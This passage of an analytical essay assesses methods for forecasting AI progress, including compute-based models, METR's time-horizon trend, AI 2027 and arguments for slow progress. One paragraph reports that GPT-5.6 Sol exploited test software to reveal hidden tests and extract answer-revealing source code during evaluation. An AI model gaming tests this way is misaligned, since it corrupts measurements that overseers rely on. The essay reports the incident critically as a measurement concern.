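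The report's main fault was overconfidence. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, pointed out in a review that Cotra had used single values for the speed of algorithmic progress and the fall in computing prices, where she should have used ranges. If she had allowed algorithms to improve by a factor of 1.3 to 3 a year, the simple formula would have given dates from 2033 to 2042, and her probability of transformative AI by 2031 would have been above 10%.

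Yudkowsky's substantive objection was that researchers would find new methods that made the old compute estimates irrelevant. Since 2024, companies have improved their systems partly by having them reason for longer before answering, which takes more compute when they run. Alexander thinks this is too small a change to count as a new paradigm. Critics reply that it explains much of the recent speed-up, and that Epoch estimates GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was the better model. Nobody defined a "new paradigm" in advance, so the dispute is hard to settle. Yudkowsky also argued that AI would come before 2050 either because existing methods worked sooner than Cotra expected or because researchers replaced them. Progress since 2021 fits that argument better than his claim that compute is uninformative.

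### If the spending stops

A compute-based forecast depends on someone paying for the compute, just as the American fusion plan of 1976 depended on funding. Cotra also forecast the spending, which the fusion planners did not, so a tester can eventually check her predicted date for transformative AI against what happened.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). They spent about $410 billion in 2025. The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) that the build-out had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more cash than their businesses brought in. In November the Bank of England warned that AI borrowing was adding to risks in the financial system,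 according to Reuters's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

The formula gives a rough estimate of what would happen if spending on the largest training runs stopped growing after 2026. Suppose compute per dollar still grows by about 40% a year, which is within the range Crox used, and algorithms still improve threefold each year. Effective compute then grows about 4.2 times a year, which is more than Cotra expected with rising budgets, and the date moves from 2032 to 2035. But researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so algorithmic progress might also slow. If it fell to the 1.3 times a year that Cotra assumed, the date would move to about 2048.

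Alexander guesses that a collapse in investment would delay AI by only a year or two. In his comments he argues that Google would probably survive, hire its rivals' researchers and buy their data centres cheaply. One reader objected that investors would also stop paying for new chip factories, so the supply of compute would stop accelerating.

AI companies have one advantage over the fusion programme of the 1980s, which had nothing to sell. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). The company still made an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because of expensive computing contracts.

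## Benchmark trends and METR's time horizon

Benchmark-based forecasts of AI extend a trend in performance, so they don't need to estimate how much compute a goal requires. The trend people extend most often is METR's time horizon. When METR introduced it in 2025, it had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, and it has grown faster since then.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR's staff first collect tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark as passed or failed. They then pay skilled professionals to attempt them, and usually take the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) Next an AI agent attempts each task six times. Finally, they fit a curve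 that relates the agent's success rate to the length of the task:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)ᵇ)

The constant b sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. The success rate is 50% when the task length equals the horizon. If b is 1, an agent with a four-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. That is close to METR's 2025 finding, described in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), that agents could do at 80% reliability only what they had done at 50% reliability about 14 months earlier.

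The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

### Extending the trend from early 2025

Suppose a forecaster in March 2025 has only METR's first results. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. METR's headline doubling time was seven months, but it also noted that growth might have sped up to a doubling every four months in 2024. The forecaster can extend either trend:

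horizon = 50 minutes × 2^(months since February 2025 ÷ doubling time)

| Date | Model | Seven-month trend | Four-month trend | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.5 hours | 2.4 hours | 2.3 hours |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.0 hours | 4.0 hours | About 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.7 hours | 6.7 hours | About 12 hours |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.1 hours | 13 hours | About 11 hours |
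| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 6.7 hours | 32 hours | About a work week |

The last estimate comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published for METR on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the work-week figure and a doubling time of 3.6 months, citing The Information.

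If a work week is 40 hours, the seven-month trend was too low by a factor of six. It wouldn't have reached 40 hours until about May 2028, a year and a half after METR reported a time horizon of that length. The four-month trend was only about 20% too low. The standard forecast of the time horizon was therefore too late, unlike the fusion forecasts of the 1980s and 1990s, which were decades too early.

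The forecaster's choice of which years to use mattered here too. The most recent data gave the least wrong forecast for fusion in 1995, because progress was slowing, and the better forecast for AI in 2025, because progress was speeding up. But a short stretch of data contains more noise, and the four-month trend rested on about a year of models.

Forecasters who knew that progress might have sped up still expected too little. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of the time horizon at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a forecast she made in January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her forecast to 24 hours in case the recent trend was faster,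 and gave a 20% chance that the horizon would exceed about 40 hours. The longest horizon reached about 40 hours in November.

This is a good result for extrapolation, but the test covers only 21 months. The Air Force speed curve worked for four years and then failed over the next 21 years.

### How reliable the measurements are

The long horizons are much less certain than the early ones. METR warned in May 2026 that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Cotra notes that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite had few long tasks and the model could already do most of the shorter ones. METR (2026) acknowledged that staff had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the suite released in January 2026, so most of the lengths were estimates. The November update helps by adding longer tasks, but it also means that the first and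 last rows of the table come from different tests.

Some models also cheat. While METR was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited the test software to reveal hidden tests, and in one task it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) normally counts cheating as failure, which gives the 11-hour time horizon in the table. Counting it as success gives more than 270 hours. This change in scoring alone adds 4.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the latest rate.

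The growth rate has held up better than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, shifting the whole trend line without changing its slope. The slope would be affected if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias.

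*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) finds that the time humans need for a task predicts fairly well how hard it is for AI, except for an irregular stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Most of the evidence for this comes from tasks that take less than a day, but forecasts extend the relationship to tasks that take months or years.

### Epoch's Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, helps check whether the speed-up is peculiar to METR's tasks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a METR assessment which found that Anthropic's progress on the index since October 2025 had been about twice as fast as before. Both series therefore show a speed-up, but they aren't independent evidence, because both rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers, where AI companies'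 training methods work best.

The units are a bigger problem. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has a good vertical axis. One degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody knows whether five points on the index are the same improvement at 120 as at 170. Stretching the top of the scale could turn steady progress into accelerating progress without changing the order of the models. An hour of human work is a more natural unit, but going from one-hour to two-hour tasks may still be a larger or smaller step than going from one-year to two-year tasks.

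### From a height on the chart to an event

Both the time horizon and the fusion triple product rose smoothly for years, and in both cases a forecaster has to choose the level that counts as success. Fusion scientists could use theory to calculate the triple product at which a plasma at the right temperature nearly heats itself. Nobody has an equation that links a time horizon of 100 or 1,000 hours to the point at which a company can do without its engineers.

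So the AI series has been a better guide than the fusion series to whether the line will keep rising, but it is a weaker guide to what happens when the line reaches the forecast level.

METR gives several reasons why an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't do every job with an eight-hour day. The professionals in its tests know nothing about the project beforehand, so they resemble freelancers or new hires more than experienced staff. The tasks are well specified and a computer scores them, while most jobs involve other people and results that are hard to score. The tasks also come from a few technical fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other work, including self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar trends but very different horizon lengths. METR expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to vary by several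 factors of ten.

We can convert such a gap into time. If AI's horizon on some necessary part of a job is a hundredth of its horizon on software, that part is 6.6 doublings behind. AI's horizon on that part would reach its current software horizon in about two years if it doubled every 3.6 months, the latest rate, and in nearly four years if it doubled every seven months.

The November update included tests of work that needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because companies train models by letting them try problems and rewarding correct answers, which works well for code and mathematics but is much harder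 when the question is which research project to pursue and the answer takes a year to arrive.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark horizons with figures OpenAI and Google published on AI's work inside their companies. At 80% success, the benchmark horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if it stayed constant, real work would trail the benchmark by about 18 months at the latest doubling rate. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer, possibly much longer.

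The comparison is indirect because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from scores on Epoch's index instead of using METR's measurements. Critics have replied that the index may be the wrong starting point, that some of the internal tasks may be impossible, and that Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable data, may be far ahead. Even if the true gap is a third of Naam's estimate, a forecaster who reads a date for real work straight off METR's chart will still be about a year too early.

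### How *AI 2027* and its successor chose their thresholds

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. It relies on METR's trend, which it projects will speed up until AI systems can do software tasks that take people years. Its team, the AI Futures Project, later called the time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" (quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*).

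Its successor, the AI Futures Model, forecasts several milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, a system good enough that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters choose the time horizon they think such a system would have. They then estimate how much effective compute it would take to reach that horizon, and simulate when a company will have that much, allowing for AI speeding up its own development.

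The time horizon a forecaster requires is a judgment. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he required at 80% success from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. His median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the same update, so most of the shift came from faster measured growth and other changes.

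A simple extrapolation shows how much depends on the threshold. It starts from the 3.1 hours at 80% success that METR reported in May 2026, and follows *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) in counting 167 hours as a work month and 2,000 as a work year.

| Horizon required at 80% success | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| One work month | April 2028 | September 2029 |
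| One work year | June 2029 | October 2031 |
| Three work years | January 2030 | September 2032 |

Any threshold from a month to three years is defensible, and combining these thresholds with the two growth rates gives dates that span more than four years. Kokotajlo's date of mid-2028 is about a year earlier than the table's date for his one-year threshold because his model lets growth accelerate.

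By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had acknowledged this weakness themselves, writing in their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways to set the requirement, based on AI companies' revenue and on "uplift," meaning how much AI speeds up the companies' engineers. For uplift they extrapolate the speed-up minus one, so going from 1.5 times as fast to twice as fast counts as a doubling, from 0.5 to 1. Uplift is closer to the event they care about than a test score is, but forecasters still have to decide how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide.

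### Criticisms of the two models

Much of the early criticism concerned the assumption of accelerating growth. In one version of the *AI 2027* forecast, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 45 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite within four years whether it starts at an hour or a second. The blogger titotal made this objection in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). Stine's speed curve reached infinity in 1982 by the same mathematics, and the forecast proves too much in the same way, because its curve gives an early date almost regardless of the evidence about where AI is today.

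The forecasters justified the assumption by arguing that someone who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year project with few new skills, so later doublings may be easier than early ones. Stine had no such argument for speed. But METR found that an ordinary exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity. The August update listed disagreement about acceleration as one of the method's main weaknesses.

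Early results went against *AI 2027*. In August 2025 GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, and a commenter in tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025) pointed out that the scenario's accelerating curve required four hours by the end of the year. METR's 3.1-hour result came in May 2026, so the curve was at least four months too early. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) published a score of their own work, which is unusual for forecasters, and found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised that to roughly 75% in July as more data came in.

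In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

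They responded by forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. They tried several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
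| Trend in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in uplift per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Trend in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks because the methods extrapolate from recent measures of the same kind of progress, several of them from the same company. If AI's effect on research is smaller than METR and the staff think, most of the dates will be wrong. METR's estimate also covers only one company, and Anthropic made METR redact much of the evidence, which Naam criticized.

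If a model gave an event less than a 4% chance and the event happened, the model was probably flawed. Filtering the model's runs to match the new data, as the first row does, corrects its starting point but keeps its other assumptions. The authors say their search for what went wrong is preliminary and reached no firm conclusion.

Their dates have also moved in both directions, from 2027 in the original scenario to late 2029 for the Automated Coder, and then back to 2027 for a more advanced system. It is reasonable to revise a forecast after learning something new. But these milestones require AI to do research well, and the November tests found that the benchmark trend is least informative about judgment. So a long time horizon is better evidence that an Automated Coder is near than that a Superhuman AI Researcher is.

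### An audit borrowed from finance

Investors who backtest trading strategies face a related problem. If you try 200 worthless strategies and each has a 5% chance of looking good by luck, about ten will. The best of the 200 will have an excellent record that doesn't predict its future returns. In his self-published book *The Validation Crisis*, Saks (2026) argues that AI forecasters make the same mistake when they try different data windows, curves and assumptions and publish a range that doesn't account for how many they tried. Saks, an engineer who builds automated trading systems, says he has made this mistake six or seven times.

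Saks borrows two remedies. The first is walk-forward validation, a backtest that starts from the forecast's publication date, like the time-horizon test above. The second widens the forecast's range according to how many versions the forecaster could have tried. In finance, this is a correction to the Sharpe ratio, which measures an investment's average return against how much its returns fluctuate. Saks adapts it into a "Deflated Capability Forecast" and applies it to work by Cotra, Davidson, METR and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and to the surveys of AI researchers. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in 2024 that effective compute would grow by about five orders of magnitude between 2023 and 2027.

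Saks judges METR's work fairly favourably. When METR enlarged its task suite by a third and retested the same models, the long-run doubling time held. Saks counts this as a check on the measurement, but says that extrapolation to tasks lasting weeks or months remains untested. Davidson's model has about 70 adjustable inputs, which makes it unusually open but also means that someone could change more than 2,400 different pairs of inputs together.

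Before doing the calculation, Saks recorded a prediction that his method would widen Aschenbrenner's range by a factor of at least 2.3. The actual factor was 1.285. At that rate, a four-year range would grow to just over five years, while he had expected more than nine. He reports the failed prediction in the book's opening pages and blames his habit of setting the figure by intuition.

On Saks's method, a factor of 1.285 means that the range was somewhat too narrow. This is a much weaker criticism than a reader might expect from the book's subtitle, *Why the AGI Timeline Debate is Built on Unvalidated Forecasting*.

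Modestly widening a forecast range can still be useful. The two trends available in March 2025 gave a range of 6.7 to 32 hours for November 2026, and the result of about 40 hours fell outside it. Widening that range by a factor of 1.285, measured in doublings, gives 5.3 to 39.6 hours, which almost reaches the result. This is only one case, and the factor was calculated for a different forecast, so the near-match is partly luck.

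Saks admits that the tools fit AI badly. The financial correction assumes that each period's returns are independent and come from the same unchanging process, while AI progress builds on itself and its speed changes. The correction also requires the number of versions the forecaster tried, which forecasters rarely publish and may not know. An auditor who has to guess that number can make the range wider or narrower by guessing differently, which is the freedom the method is supposed to remove. A forecast of AGI will also produce only one result, whereas a trading strategy produces a return every day.

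The correction also doesn't change the threshold. It can widen the range of dates on which the time horizon reaches one work year, but if an Automated Coder needs a time horizon of ten work years, or abilities that METR's tasks don't measure, the whole range is wrong as a forecast of when one will arrive.

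## Arguments for slow AI progress put to the same test

People who expect slow AI progress also reason from general patterns. Applied to past cases, their arguments can err in the opposite direction, by predicting a long wait for something that soon arrived or an early end to a trend that continued.

### Every exponential becomes an S-curve

Nothing can grow exponentially forever. In an epidemic, cases double at a steady rate while almost everyone can still catch the disease, then slow down as the virus runs out of people to infect. The usual formula for such an S-curve is

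size = ceiling ÷ (1 + 2^((midpoint − now) ÷ doubling time))

The midpoint is the date when growth stops speeding up and the size reaches half the ceiling. Long before then, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the curve is nearly exponential.

The argument that AI progress will eventually level off is true but gives no date. If you double an S-curve's ceiling and move its midpoint one doubling time later, the early part of the curve is almost unchanged. So an S-curve for AI's time horizon with a ceiling of 100 hours would look like one with a ceiling of 100,000 hours today, although at the latest growth rate their midpoints would be about three years apart. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting an S-curve to its data, since tiny differences in the early points lead to very different ceilings.

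The slowdown is also hard to see at first. The S-curve is only 11% below the exponential three doublings before the midpoint, 33% below one doubling before, and 50% below at the midpoint. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%. A forecaster using such data could easily miss a real slowdown until about the midpoint, or mistake noise for one.

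The S-curve argument alone can't distinguish trends that are about to stop from trends with decades left. It gives the same answer for every technology, so its likelihood ratio is 1. A sceptic has to add a date, and several who did so were too early.

### Forecasters who called the turn too early

Astral Codex Ten collects three examples, including the United Nations' birth-rate projections, in which declines level off too soon. Birth rates may finally have levelled off in South Korea, but they are still falling in Colombia and Chile. The RAND population panel of 1964 similarly expected population growth to slow sooner than it did.

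Another example comes from the energy researcher Auke Hoekstra, who charted the solar projections in the International Energy Agency's yearly *World Energy Outlook*. Year after year, the agency projected that new installations would level off, but they kept growing. The world added about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2010 and more than 400 in 2023, with annual installations doubling roughly every three years. The projections are scenarios that assume particular government policies, so, as with the American fusion plan, the agency is less at fault than anyone who used them as forecasts.

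The third is a forecast about AI. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a preprint dated 9 February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's midpoint was 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint's date.

tdo gives METR's estimates as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released that April, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. An S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at the midpoint, so that curve should level off at about three and a half hours.

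| METR published | Model | Time horizon | Multiple of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.7 hours | 0.8 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours | 1.4 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 3.4 |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | About 11 hours | 3.1 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About 40 hours | 11 |

METR published its figure for Opus 4.5 seven weeks before the date on the preprint, but the preprint's data stopped one model earlier. METR added Opus 4.6 eleven days after the preprint, and even the lower bound of that model's 95% interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling.

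The S-curve had fitted the old data very well, with an average squared error about a twelfth that of METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues measured errors in hours of horizon, while METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon. With squared errors in hours, a 10% miss on a 160-minute horizon counts 1,600 times as much as a 10% miss on a four-minute one, so the last few models largely determined the shape of the curve. The team acknowledged that the comparison was unfair and that they had tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

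Their second model has a better argument behind it. It treats the time horizon as a product:

horizon = constant × base ability × (1 + constant × gain from reasoning)

Base ability comes from training larger models on more data, and the gain from reasoning comes from training a model to work through a problem before answering. Each follows its own S-curve. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of several S-curves can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last one passes its midpoint, as long as new ones keep arriving. Stine's speed curve had the same structure, with a new vehicle taking over whenever the old one levelled off. Ge and colleagues put the midpoint for base ability in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026, so without another breakthrough, progress would flatten from about July 2026.

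Progress had not slowed by November. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of about 40 hours was more than three times the highest earlier figure in the table, although METR had changed its tests in between, and Faisal reports that the doubling time was still 3.6 months. The team could answer that another breakthrough had occurred, but that would be hard to check because nobody had defined a breakthrough beforehand.

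METR's seven-month trend, the exponential that Ge and colleagues criticized, also failed, since it was too low for November 2026 by a factor of six. They were right that the data didn't support steady seven-month doublings, but progress departed from that trend by speeding up. They had said that they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and that continued exponential growth was also plausible. The later conference version has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and keeps the claim that the midpoint has passed.

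A safer way to choose between curves is to test how well each predicts data that wasn't used to fit it. Epoch AI did this for four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, apparently because of reasoning models. The long-run trend is still uncertain. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* compares straight, accelerating and flattening curves for METR's data and concludes that the choice between them depends largely on a forecaster's prior beliefs.

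An argument for slow progress is easier to test if it names a cause and a date. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The expected cause was a limit on how fast companies could scale up reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and the training rewards its successes. While reinforcement learning used only a small share of companies' compute, they could increase it much faster than their total compute. Once it takes a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the total. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the rate reported in November, so the slowdown hadn't shown up by then. The prediction could still come true by the end of 2027, and it will have failed if it doesn't, whereas "all exponentials end"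 sets no date by which it could be proved wrong.

### Deployment always takes longer than people think

An online essay argued for long AI timelines because most technologies take decades to spread after they are invented, people overrate how general current AI systems are, and regulation will slow things down. A commenter replied that these arguments proved too much, because they applied to almost any technology, such as self-driving cars, 3D printing, reusable rockets, smartphones and virtual-reality headsets.

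That list is less damaging than it looks. Smartphones are a good counterexample, since most American adults owned one by 2013, six years after Apple released the iPhone. Around 1980, consultants told AT&T to expect about 900,000 American mobile phone users in 2000, but there were more than 100 million. However, predictions of delays for self-driving cars and virtual-reality headsets would have been right.

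A rule that always predicts delay would have had mixed results with reusable rockets. It would have been right about the Space Shuttle. NASA planned to fly it dozens of times a year, and it never flew more than nine times in a year. But the rule would have missed how quickly reuse spread once it was cheap. SpaceX first landed an orbital rocket's booster in 2015, reflew one in 2017, and within a few years was launching most of its rockets with used boosters.

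The essayist replied that the argument had an unstated premise that current forecasts left out these delays. If forecasters had allowed for them and still expected AI soon, the essayist would have no objection. The essay was meant to add some evidence for one side, not to weigh all the evidence on both.

This answer saves the argument by narrowing it from "technology is always late" to "this forecast has no allowance for delay," which a reader can check. Cotra's report, for example, says little about delay, and the critic agreed. But her definition of transformative AI sets adoption aside, so slow adoption can't change her date and can only postpone the growth that follows.

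The critic also thought that allowing for these delays might add five years to a forecast, but wouldn't turn a short one into 50 years. He argued that other neglected factors would bring the date forward, and that nobody had shown whether these outnumbered the ones that would delay it.

The roles were reversed in the discussion of regulation. Another reader argued that governments would have to allow AI, because a country that banned it would fall behind its competitors. The essayist replied that by the same reasoning no country would overregulate anything, and gave nuclear power as a counterexample, saying it could be ten times cheaper under better rules. The reader answered that old American reactors whose construction costs were already paid off produced electricity for about $29 a megawatt-hour, against $31 for the cheapest solar and $28 for gas, so better rules couldn't have made it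 ten times cheaper. The dispute then depended on the economics of reactors.

Evidence about AI itself avoids this problem. Naam estimates that on 1 September 2026 the best model's benchmark horizon at 80% success was 26.7 hours. That was 133 times the figure OpenAI measured on its own internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. The benchmark figure is a reconstruction, and the comparison covers only a few months at two companies. Still, this evidence is a reason to expect delay in AI that wouldn't apply equally to smartphones.

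### A wait of 372 years

The economist Robin Hanson asked acquaintances in AI how far their subfields had moved toward human-level ability over the previous 20 years. The typical answer was 5% to 10%. At that pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. In a later tally of Hanson's survey, the estimate was 372 years.

The straight line leaves out how fast the effort was growing. During the 20 years before 2012, the compute available to AI researchers rose roughly a thousandfold. If compute had stopped growing, there would be little reason to expect another 5% in the next 20 years. If it keeps growing as before, it will increase by a factor of about 10⁵⁶ over 372 years (18.6 periods of 20 years, with a thousandfold increase in each).

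Critics of the estimate did the calculation more carefully, assuming that the world economy and spending on the largest training run would both grow 3.5% a year, and that the price of computing would fall tenfold every 7.7 years. The computation used in the largest run would then grow by a factor of about 10⁵³, from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to 10⁷⁶ FLOP. Cotra estimated that rerunning all of animal evolution would take 10⁴¹ FLOP. Evolution produced human intelligence, so either the straight line is wrong or human engineers will need vastly more computation than evolution used.

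A defender could say that even with unlimited computers, researchers wouldn't know what to build. But then the number of researchers and their funding should matter, and both were growing too.

The critics' explanation was that people misjudge fractions when growth is exponential. One dollar that earns 10% a year takes about 241 years to become $10 billion. It reaches $1 billion, a tenth of the goal, after about 217 years. Someone who multiplied 217 by ten would expect the goal to take about 2,170 years in total, but only 24 more are needed.

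The speed record for crewed flight gives a historical check. In late 1953, 50 years after the Wright brothers' first flight, the record was about 1,290 mph, or 7% of the speed needed to orbit the Earth. Extending that progress in a straight line would have put orbital speed more than 600 years away, but Gagarin reached orbit eight years later. Counting doublings from the Wrights' 30 mph gives a much better forecast of around 1988, since pilots had completed about 59% of the doublings needed by 1953. That forecast is still 27 years late, because Gagarin was launched on a rocket.

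Answers to the question also depend heavily on who is asked. In the 2016 survey of AI researchers, the same method gave 36 years across all respondents and 142 years among those who had spent at least 20 years in their subfield. Even 142 years implies a training run of about 10⁴³ FLOP, more than Cotra's figure for evolution. By Hanson's estimate, between 2012 and 2026 AI should have covered about 4% of the distance. By 2026, AI could complete software tasks that take a person a work week about half the time. Software is only one subfield, but 4% seems too low for that much progress.

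### Lindy's law as the default

Astral Codex Ten recommends using Lindy's law to estimate how long a trend will last when nobody understands what drives it. Comedians at a New York delicatessen devised this rule of thumb to predict how long shows would run. It is often stated as "a trend lasts, on average, as long again as it has already lasted."

The mathematics assumes that you come upon the trend at a random moment in its life, so that the share of its life already over is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Then

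chance of stopping within t years = 1 − years elapsed ÷ (years elapsed + t)

The chance that a trend lasts another t years is one half when t equals the years already elapsed. "On average" therefore has to mean the median, because under this formula a few trends last so long that the mean is infinite. If AI's rapid progress began in 2019, seven years have elapsed, and the chance that it stops within two more is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. The chance that it lasts until 2040 is 7/21, or 33%.

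Here is the same rule for two trends that stopped, with AI for comparison:

| Trend | Began | Asked in | Chance of stopping within two years | Median end | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokamak triple product | 1969 | 1995 | 7% | 2021 | No new record since 1995 |
| Crewed aeroplane speed | 1903 | 1965 | 3% | 2027 | Last record in 1967 |
| AI progress | 2019 | 2026 | 22% | 2033 | Still rising in November 2026 |

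The rule assigned a low probability to what soon happened in both historical cases. It would also have given the AI trend lower odds of continuing than either historical trend, only because the AI trend is younger.

Two failures don't refute a rule that gives probabilities, particularly as we picked years just before the trends stopped. An event with a 3% chance should happen about once in 33 cases. If you apply the rule in every year of a trend's life, its median forecast will be too short half the time and too long half the time, as a median should be. For a trend that lasts 64 years, as aeroplane speed did, it is too short in the first 32 years and too long in the last 32. But people ask about a trend once it has become impressive enough to argue about, which may be early or late in its life, and the rule can't be used to work out which.

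Lindy's law also ignores what people already know. In 1995 it gave a 28% chance that fusion's trend would stop within ten years. Forecasters who had read the published schedules knew that the next big machine wouldn't run before 2005, so a long gap was close to certain. For aeroplanes, an engineer could have pointed to the heat at high speed, and an economist to the lack of customers. Astral Codex Ten recommends the rule only for people without such knowledge, and recommends that anyone who predicts an early halt to AI progress either model its causes or accept something like the rule's odds.

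Even then, the odds depend on when you think the trend began. The chance of a halt within two years falls to 18% if you count from 2017, which Astral Codex Ten gives as the date of the first GPT model, and rises to 50% if you count from the speed-up in 2024. In the second case, though, only the faster growth would stop, and AI could go on improving at the old seven-month pace.

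## How often long trends stop, and why

Lindy's law estimates how much longer a trend will last from its age alone. A record of many trends, both stopped and continuing, would give a forecaster more information. Supersonic airliners, fusion and self-driving cars can't serve as that record because people remember them for their missed dates, which makes them a biased sample.

### The trouble with famous failures

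If a tester picks only technologies that failed to arrive, every prediction of "soon" will be wrong. Suppose a method predicts "soon" for 100 technologies and 80 arrive on time, so it is right 80% of the time. A critic who tests it on three of the 20 misses will find it wrong every time, and an enthusiast could make the opposite mistake by testing it on three of the 80 successes.

Failures can still show how often a method predicts "soon" for technologies that stalled, which is one of the two probabilities in a likelihood ratio. But using only famous failures makes that rate look too high. A technology becomes famous for not arriving only if many people expected it, often because a trend pointed that way. People have forgotten the stalled technologies that never looked promising, so the sample leaves out cases where the method would have correctly predicted "not soon".

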